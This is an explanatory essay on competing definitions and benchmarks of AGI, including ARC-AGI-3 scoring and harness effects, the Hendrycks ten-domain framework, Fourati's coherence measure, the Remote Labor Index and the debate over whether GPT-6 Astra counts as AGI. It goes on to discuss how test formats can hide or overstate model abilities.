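Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those it practised in. The formula compares systems at a given level of skill. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, and both start with 20 units of useful knowledge. If one needs 30 units of practice and the other needs 180, their totals are 50 and 200, so the first player counts as four times as intelligent on this task.

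Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The foundation defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize counts the actions an AI system needs on each level and compares the total with the median for those who completed the level in a group of about 500 members of the public.

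This approach can expose a system that has only memorised answers, which a test of knowledge can't do. But it doesn't count what a system already knows how to do. A surgeon with thirty years' practice would get credit only for how quickly she learns something new, not for being able to operate. Separating the ability to learn from existing skill is reasonable, but a patient would prefer her to a brilliant beginner because she can already operate. Boring similarly put the hard-won knowledge of the army's surgeons outside intelligence.

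The benchmark also measures less than Chollet's definition requires. In principle, a language model's vast training should count against it as priors or experience, but counting actions in the game measures only the experience gained there. The benchmark also ignores the cost of computing. By ARC Prize's figures, human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while the cheapest of the full runs it lists for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost $17,332, enough to pay for more than 1,300 human attempts. A company deciding whether to use people or machines would care about this kind of efficiency too.

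Finally, a definition that covers "any skill a human can" acquire leaves out skills that no human can acquire. Quickly learning to navigate by magnetic fields would not make a system more intelligent under this definition, for much the same reason that a helicopter fails the Seagull Test.

The foundation's claims for its benchmarks vary. On its website, ARC Prize, it says that ARC-AGI measures general intelligence through the efficiency of learning skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) more modestly calls the ability to generalise from a few examples "a core aspect of intelligence". The more modest claim fits the benchmarks better, because someone who learns puzzle games quickly may still learn French slowly.

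### A match for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses people as the standard more directly. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To identify those abilities, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

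| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The table shows a jagged profile, with some abilities at or above human level and others far below it. The most useful result is probably the zero for long-term memory storage. In the tests for this domain, a system has to recall, for instance, an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or what it discussed with somebody yesterday. Nearly any adult can do this, but GPT-5 could not, although it got full marks in mathematics. An ordinary benchmark of separate questions would not have shown the problem, because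 the system starts each question afresh.

Both models are old by now, and later ones may have a very different profile. The table still shows how the framework works.

GPT-5's total score depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues divided up the mind. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. GPT-5's percentage scores in their ten equally weighted domains add up to 570, which gives a total of 57%. If movement and touch formed an eleventh domain with equal weight, the total would be 51.8% (570/11) if GPT-5 scored zero in it and 60.9% (670/11) if it got full marks. Including that domain could therefore lower the total by about five points or raise it by about four, without any change in GPT-5.

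This wouldn't put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, since even a perfect score in the new domain would raise its total to only 33.6%. But a model that scored 52% on the original ten domains could overtake GPT-5.

The weights inside each domain also matter. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as recognising letters (such as the missing one in "do_r") and a quarter as much as transcribing speech. Few people would weight these abilities that way when hiring an assistant. Weighting the ten domains equally is a sensible way to reward breadth, but the theory of human abilities provides no basis for treating planning and letter recognition as equally important.

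The framework also caps the score for each ability. GPT-5 received all ten points in mathematics, which covers arithmetic through calculus, and a model that proves new theorems could not score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are far smarter than educated people at some tasks, but the total can't reflect this. They also exclude specialised knowledge with economic value, so a system could reach 100% and still be unable to prepare a company's tax return. For this reason, they don't offer the score as a forecast of which jobs AI could take over.

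### A stricter way to average

In an ordinary average, strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good its mathematics. He keeps the ten domains but combines them with a family of averages

M(p) = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

where the sᵢ are the domain scores and the number p sets how far a strong score can compensate for a weak one. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, and the geometric mean takes its place. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Two scores of 50 give 50 every time. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

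GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.) Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so GPT-5 scores almost zero for about half the range of p. Raising its memory score from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its ordinary average but about 30 to its coherence score.

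Fourati argues that complex systems are often only as good as their weakest part, and that in people, poor working memory holds back reasoning. This is plausible for some jobs, since a personal assistant that forgets every conversation overnight isn't much use. But a translator of single documents could do excellent work without remembering yesterday's, and a harness that stores notes might supply some of the missing memory. The formula treats every domain as a bottleneck, even though whether a weakness is a bottleneck depends on the task.

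He also points out that the new scores are closer than the old ones to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58%, and a stronger version of it scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%, and it scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because the benchmarks have different scales, there are only two models, and a harder benchmark would have matched a lower score just as well.

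The bigger problem is that the coherence score is even more sensitive than the ordinary average to where the domains begin and end. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two domains, and GPT-5 scored 0% on storing and 40% on retrieving. If they had treated memory as one domain, with a score of 20%, GPT-5's ordinary average over nine domains would have been 61%. Its coherence score would have risen to about 54%, because there would no longer be a zero. Merging the two domains would have raised the coherence score as much as giving GPT-5 a real, though limited, long-term memory.

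A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one-millionth of a point. The geometric mean of GPT-5's published domain scores is then about 10%, but it would be about 39% if he had used one point instead. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell one-millionth of a point from one point, so a buyer would learn more from the ten separate numbers.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

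Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but not the same ten. Its faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Under the proposed protocol, testers give an AI system tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen. They give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, then work out where the system falls in the range of human results for each faculty.

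The two lists divide intelligence differently, and this affects how prominent each ability is. Understanding other people is one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties. The nearest equivalent in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. It counts for 2 points out of 100, as part of reasoning. Speed is a separate domain in their framework but isn't one of Google DeepMind's faculties.

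Comparing a system with a sample of people is better than using a fixed mark for "a well-educated adult", because testers measure how well people do instead of assuming it. But the comparison has limits that IQ tests share. If a system beats everyone in the sample, its rank doesn't show by how much. And if the system has an ability that no human has, there is nobody to compare it with.

### Economically valuable work

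Employers and investors mostly want to know what work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). This definition has the advantage of being about results, so a system could qualify even if it thought in a completely alien way.

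The meaning of "most" is less clear. An economy might have 70 carers who earn $20,000 a year each and 30 engineers who earn $60,000. If a system outperformed every engineer but no carer, it would outperform people in 30% of the jobs, but those jobs would account for 56% of total pay. It would therefore be AGI only if "most" were measured by pay. If cheap AI then pushed engineers' pay down to $20,000, their share of total pay would also fall to 30%, and the same system would no longer be AGI by either measure.

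Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement, since wages, regulation and institutions help determine what counts as economically valuable. She thinks it favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. Under a strict reading, looking after a child has economic value when a nanny is paid to do it, but not when a parent does the same work unpaid at home.

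The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, turns part of this idea into a benchmark. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

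That is very fast progress on work that somebody was willing to pay for, and no test of working memory could have shown it. However, the strict scoring rule may miss improvements in work that still fails. An agent that does 90% of a project well and botches the rest can get the same zero as one that produces nothing, though a freelancer might save days by starting from its draft. The index also covers only work that a person can do alone and remotely, which excludes nursing, plumbing and most management.

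### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

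Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that AGI had arrived. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so neither man was neutral. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

The evidence on Astra points in different directions depending on the definition.

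| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize: acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | Used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Passes on these games; other skills open |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | At least as good as a professional on about 21% of Remote Labor Index projects | Fails on this kind of work |
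| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | No published score | Open |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Nobody can compute the score | None, because the scale has no threshold for AGI |

The first row is the strongest evidence for Brockman's view, and he cited the benchmark himself. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Before Astra arrived, the foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its decision is consistent with its definition of intelligence, because a few dozen or even a few hundred games can't represent "any skill".

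The second row is awkward for OpenAI because the definition is its own. The index counts a result as a success even if it only matches the professional's, so Astra outperformed people on at most 21% of the projects. Freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, and Astra may do better elsewhere. Brockman stressed its speed with spreadsheets, forms and web pages, which is useful in many office jobs. But a claim that Astra outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" would need evidence from the rest of the economy and an explanation of why the freelance projects were untypical.

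Walsh's test is harder to pass than any in the table. He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and one childish mistake would be enough to show that it hadn't. No person has all human cognitive capabilities either. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system with one well-educated adult rather than with everyone's combined abilities. Walsh's eight-year-old example would still matter under their definition, since a system has to earn every point and most of their tasks are simple. A company choosing software could reasonably ignore the same mistake if it had nothing to do with the job.

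Johnson rejected the claim for another reason, arguing that nobody has a definition or measure of AGI stable enough to support it. If she is right, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either, and more testing can't settle the dispute. Tests can still answer narrower questions, such as whether Astra can finish most freelance projects to a professional standard, which it could not do in November 2026.

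OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". The company's president used the term that week to introduce a product.

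## When an AI system fails a test, is the ability missing?

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra mastered in September. Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI investigated the low score and found that the test software had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every move. Sol's success in mathematics alone would not have shown that the score was wrong, because a system can be very good at mathematics but bad at games.

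### The games and the score

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels, played without instructions on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, then sees how the grid has changed. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. In one game the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

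The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to test reasoning rather than knowledge. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

*VISTA* (2026) gives the formula that the official scoring software uses to turn action counts into a score:

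level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. If people needed 10 actions, an AI system that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

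Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. A system that finished every level of every game, but took 3.6 times as many actions as people, would score about 7.8%. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. These scores are nearly the same, although the first system learned every game slowly and the second learned almost nothing.

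ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to finish it. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level at a good pace, which many of the testers did not do.

### What the harness threw away

OpenAI's models reason privately about a problem before answering. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the official harness, Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the private reasoning that had led to those moves. Without its earlier plans and guesses, it had to work out the game again on every turn.

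The harness also kept only the most recent 175,000 characters of the game's history. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids. A person takes about 50 actions to complete one level of a game called vc33. If a model took as many, its first moves would be cut from the history before it finished the level.

OpenAI changed two settings, both ordinary features of the interface it sells to developers. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

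This is good evidence that the harness had hidden an ability, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI gave a score only for both changes together, so its figures don't show how much each one contributed. Even with the new settings, Sol scored below the average human tester. OpenAI estimated the human average at 48% from the official game logs, a figure that makes its model look better by comparison.

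The 38.3% is not comparable with the 7.8%, which came from a different set of 55 games. ARC Prize calls these games semi-private because it keeps them off the internet but has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests a model. The two sets may differ in difficulty. Sol did better on the public games, which ARC Prize's launch paper describes as easier than the semi-private ones and its later testing policy describes as harder.

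News coverage mixed the two sets anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that ARC Prize recorded for Claude Opus 5 in official testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. That explanation may be largely right, but there was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had been calling OpenAI's models through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

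### The case for one harness

ARC Prize chose a bare harness because, if each company brings its own software, a higher score may reflect the skill of the engineers who wrote it. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to learn a new game without special help, as the human testers did.

ARC Prize had some evidence that help designed for certain games doesn't work on others. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that results from harnesses built for particular games are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, and that the format in which models received the games was not limiting their performance.

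The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is much weaker. The Duke harness let the model search its whole history of moves by running code, and the launch paper warns that a simple rolling window of past grids quickly fills a model's memory. The jump to 97.1% could therefore mean that the model had struggled with that game because it lost track of its history. ARC Prize had most of the clues to OpenAI's finding three months before OpenAI published it.

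For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize looked for faults in the models' reasoning. Its staff used AI coding tools to go through 160 recorded games and then checked the findings by hand. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that a shape was moving as a mirror image, but then drifted through theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize took this as a failure to settle on a theory, but a person who forgot her reasons after every move might play in much the same way.

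Forgetting can't explain all the failures, though. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of this assumption into the second level and never recovered from the mistake.

The Decoder reports that after OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now tests models with two setups. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes, while a "provider adapter" also uses the provider's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising history.

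ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under both conditions, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. It did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the standard harness. TNW acknowledged making the same mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and explained that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, and the harness can't account for it.

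In the standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little in private loses that work. This explanation would fit OpenAI's diagnosis well, but ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

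A defender of the standard harness could argue that deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and that a model that neglects it deserves a lower score. Astra was good at this and invented a compact, algebra-like notation for the positions of objects and the moves it planned. But a low score with the standard harness may come from poor note-taking, poor learning or both, so the adapter is better for measuring how fast a model learns a game.

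ARC Prize also admitted that it had made a more basic mistake in expecting AI to keep needing more actions than people. It had assumed that even a system that solved a game would need far more exploration. Instead, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now thinks that the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

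Both organisations have something at stake. OpenAI sells the models and the interface, and its article ends by recommending that developers use that interface. ARC Prize's standing depends on people taking its benchmark seriously as a measure of progress towards AGI. It announced that five leading AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, though its testing policy gives donors no influence over testing and requires staff with a personal interest in a lab to stay out of decisions about that lab. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed the same kind of effect that OpenAI had reported for Sol, so the main finding doesn't depend on trusting either side.

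### Two ways to underrate a machine

Researchers readily accept that a language model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, for instance by memorising the answers. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers seldom consider the reverse, that a model can have the ability and still fail. An earlier form of this anthropocentric bias affected tests of elephants and gibbons. The paper divides the bias into two kinds.

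Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused it. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English and having it answer 1 or 2. Or they can check directly which sentence the model rates as more probable. Hu and Frank found that the direct check often gave better results. A model can evidently follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it, as many native speakers do.

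In a second example, the amount of computation changed a model's answer. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The person had to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing, the model preferred "jars". After more rounds, with no retraining and no change to the question, it correctly preferred "glow sticks".

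Sometimes the obstacle is inside the model. Researchers who trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the kind used for adding hours on a clock, found that a network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. Performance improved once further training removed those answers.

Millière and Rathkopf's second kind of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that even when a model succeeds, it lacks real competence if it reaches the answer in a different way from people. Suppose a network has a general method for addition that no schoolchild would recognise. If the method works for numbers the network has never seen, the network can add. On this view, competence depends on how widely the method works, so a stored table of sums would not be enough, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain.

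The psychologist Chaz Firestone had made a related argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He recommended putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, and, where neither works, giving each a version of the task that suits it. Some of his evidence came from images that look like television static to people but that a computer confidently labels as, say, a robin. The computer had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "static", so its answer doesn't necessarily show that it sees nothing as we do. People did much better than chance when Zhou and Firestone gave them the same kind of choice and asked them to guess the computer's label.

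By Firestone's standard, the original ARC-AGI-3 comparison was unfair to Sol. The human participants could remember their thinking from the previous turn, while Sol's memory of its thinking was wiped. The provider adapter removes that difference but doesn't make the conditions equal. People had no scratch pad, and their memory of forty earlier grids is surely much vaguer than a model's. Exactly equal conditions may be impossible, so testers have to decide which differences matter for the ability they want to measure.

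### A grammar lesson for one side only

Sometimes the unfairness is easier to remove. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) examined sentences that contain one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes just before it. Language models were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were close together, but fell below chance (50%) when three more words separated them. People did better on these harder sentences.

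Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback before the test, while the models had seen only the test sentences. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), he gave a model with 70 billion parameters a short prompt containing a few examples. The model then did better than the people and handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started at about chance on the hardest sentences.

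The examples probably showed the model what kind of text to continue. They are unlikely to have taught it the grammar, since a few sentences are far too little to learn English agreement from, and the model went on to handle deeper nesting. Practice did at least as much for the people, and may have done more. Researchers who compared trained people with untrained models could learn about the value of the training, but not much about which group was better at grammar.

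### The Illusion of Thinking

The outcome of the grammar case favored the model, but a better-known dispute, over Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, had a more mixed result.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and their colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could steadily increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15. The models had to write out every move.

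Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct method made little difference. The Apple team concluded that the models had a fundamental limit on reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that had spread further than he intended, and it contained mistakes of its own, but two of its objections were serious. The first was that long solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The second was that some of the puzzles had no solution.

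The models did have an output limit, but it can't explain the main result. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the limit would stop a model at 13 discs. The models Apple tested were already failing at about 8 discs, where the solution takes only about 2,500 tokens. Reasoning beforehand is unlikely to have used up the rest, because the models were reasoning less at that point.

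Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote it. This suggests that they knew the method, although they may have remembered the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Apple had tested a different ability, carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. A model could fail that test and still know the method, just as a person who knows how to do long division can get a long problem wrong.

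The second objection was much more damaging. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple had still scored the models as failing it. Even so, one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

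A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested the competing explanations. The researchers asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of the output limit. The models still went wrong at about 8 discs. When the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Apple was therefore partly right about the Tower of Hanoi and badly wrong about river crossings, which neither side could have established by argument. The models were all from 2025, so these results don't show what current ones can do.

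### When the excuse is too easy

Researchers who habitually blame the test can end up crediting an AI system with abilities it lacks, which is the opposite of the error that Morgan's canon can cause. A defender of the system can nearly always think of some obstacle, other than a missing ability, to explain its failure.

In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letters, which the models did badly without a program to help them.

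Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this answer, and it may well be correct. But people also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, and they manage. If a defender can blame one failure on counting, the next on memory and a third on attention, no result could be evidence against the claim that models reason by analogy. The answer about counting is worth taking seriously because its predictions could turn out false. A model should solve the shuffled problems when it can count with a program, and without one it should do badly on other tasks that need counting but no analogy.

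The same standard applies to any claim that the format caused a failure. The most convincing evidence comes from changing only the suspected obstacle and retesting the same system on the same tasks, as OpenAI did with Sol. The failures should also occur on the tasks where the obstacle applies. The output limit failed this check on the Tower of Hanoi, because the models broke down far below it. OpenAI's explanation could be checked in a similar way. If dropped moves were a large part of Sol's trouble, compaction alone should help mainly on levels that last more than about 40 moves.

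Researchers also need to check that the help didn't contain the answer. They can give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability. If its score rises just as much, the help alone explains the improvement. They can also try the help on new tasks, which is how ARC Prize found that the Duke harness gave no benefit on one of its games. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the model, as the arithmetic researchers did when they found a general method that memorised answers were hiding.

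Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that companies sometimes rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, a practice they call "benchmaxxing" (quoted in TNW). Even if the changes had no effect, the best of ten noisy runs would usually beat the first. A company that has found an obstacle should therefore settle on its new settings, report them, and then test the model on games that weren't used to choose them.

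### How much help is too much?

ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves that people made. Nobody would credit the model with learning those games, because a model that had learned nothing would get the same score.

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research, is a harder case. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what had happened so far, and used it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, and Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The models still had to discover the rules themselves, but people had told them to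 form and test a precise theory. Knowing to do that is a good part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure.

Astra needed less prompting. When ARC Prize put it in a harness where it could run code, it built its own tools for each game, including one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no computer to program. This is fair for a comparison with people, but for other purposes the combination is what matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent of this kind as a language model plus its harness.

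Changing a test's format to remove an obstacle can also remove part of the ability being tested. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that the player saw short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at the benchmark's launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. This suggests that the grids caused a large part of the model's difficulty. But some of the original puzzles depend on space, so the text versions could only approximate them. The rewritten games may be the better test if intelligence means only discovering rules by experiment, but they leave out part of it if the definition includes reasoning about shapes and positions.

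A definition of intelligence therefore has to specify which abilities count and where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The reasoning a model produces and keeps seems to be part of the system, because the model produced it and people keep theirs. A strategy written by an engineer is part of the surroundings, unless the engineer's software is part of what someone is buying.

The choice of harness still affects which model ranks first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness at 81.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably with its adapter, but doesn't name the harness. These scores give a company little reason to prefer Fable 5.2 if it will use each model with its maker's own software, but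 a fairly good reason if it plans to run both through its own bare interface.

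## Which abilities of AI systems were found outside the standard tests?

A better harness can reveal an ability that a benchmark was already designed to measure. Researchers found several other abilities of language models only by trying something outside the usual benchmarks. Some of these findings are solid, but others depend partly on an easy comparison or an unusual set-up.

### Examples in the prompt and written-out reasoning

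Until about 2020, researchers usually gave a language model extra training on a benchmark's kind of task before testing it. OpenAI then found that GPT-3 often didn't need this step. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and GPT-3 would translate it. As *Emergence* (2025) recounts, the model's internal values stay the same, so it learns the task only from the text in front of it.

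In 2022 researchers at Google found that large models solved many more mathematical word problems if the examples in the prompt included worked steps. In the problem about Maya's pencils, an example can show 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 9 = 27 instead of only "27", which makes the model more likely to work through the next problem in steps than to answer at once. Benchmarks already covered this kind of arithmetic, but the prompts testers used had hidden part of what the models could do.

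*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that many apparently new abilities come from combining prompt examples with memory and knowledge of language. A model that can do a task when given examples therefore may not be able to do it without them, though it still has the ability to do the task with them.

### Did these abilities appear suddenly?

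In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has L digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If mistakes in different digits are independent, which is only roughly true, then

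share of answers exactly right = p^L

average number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p)

For five-digit answers, four models of increasing size might score as follows.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Wrong digits per answer | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

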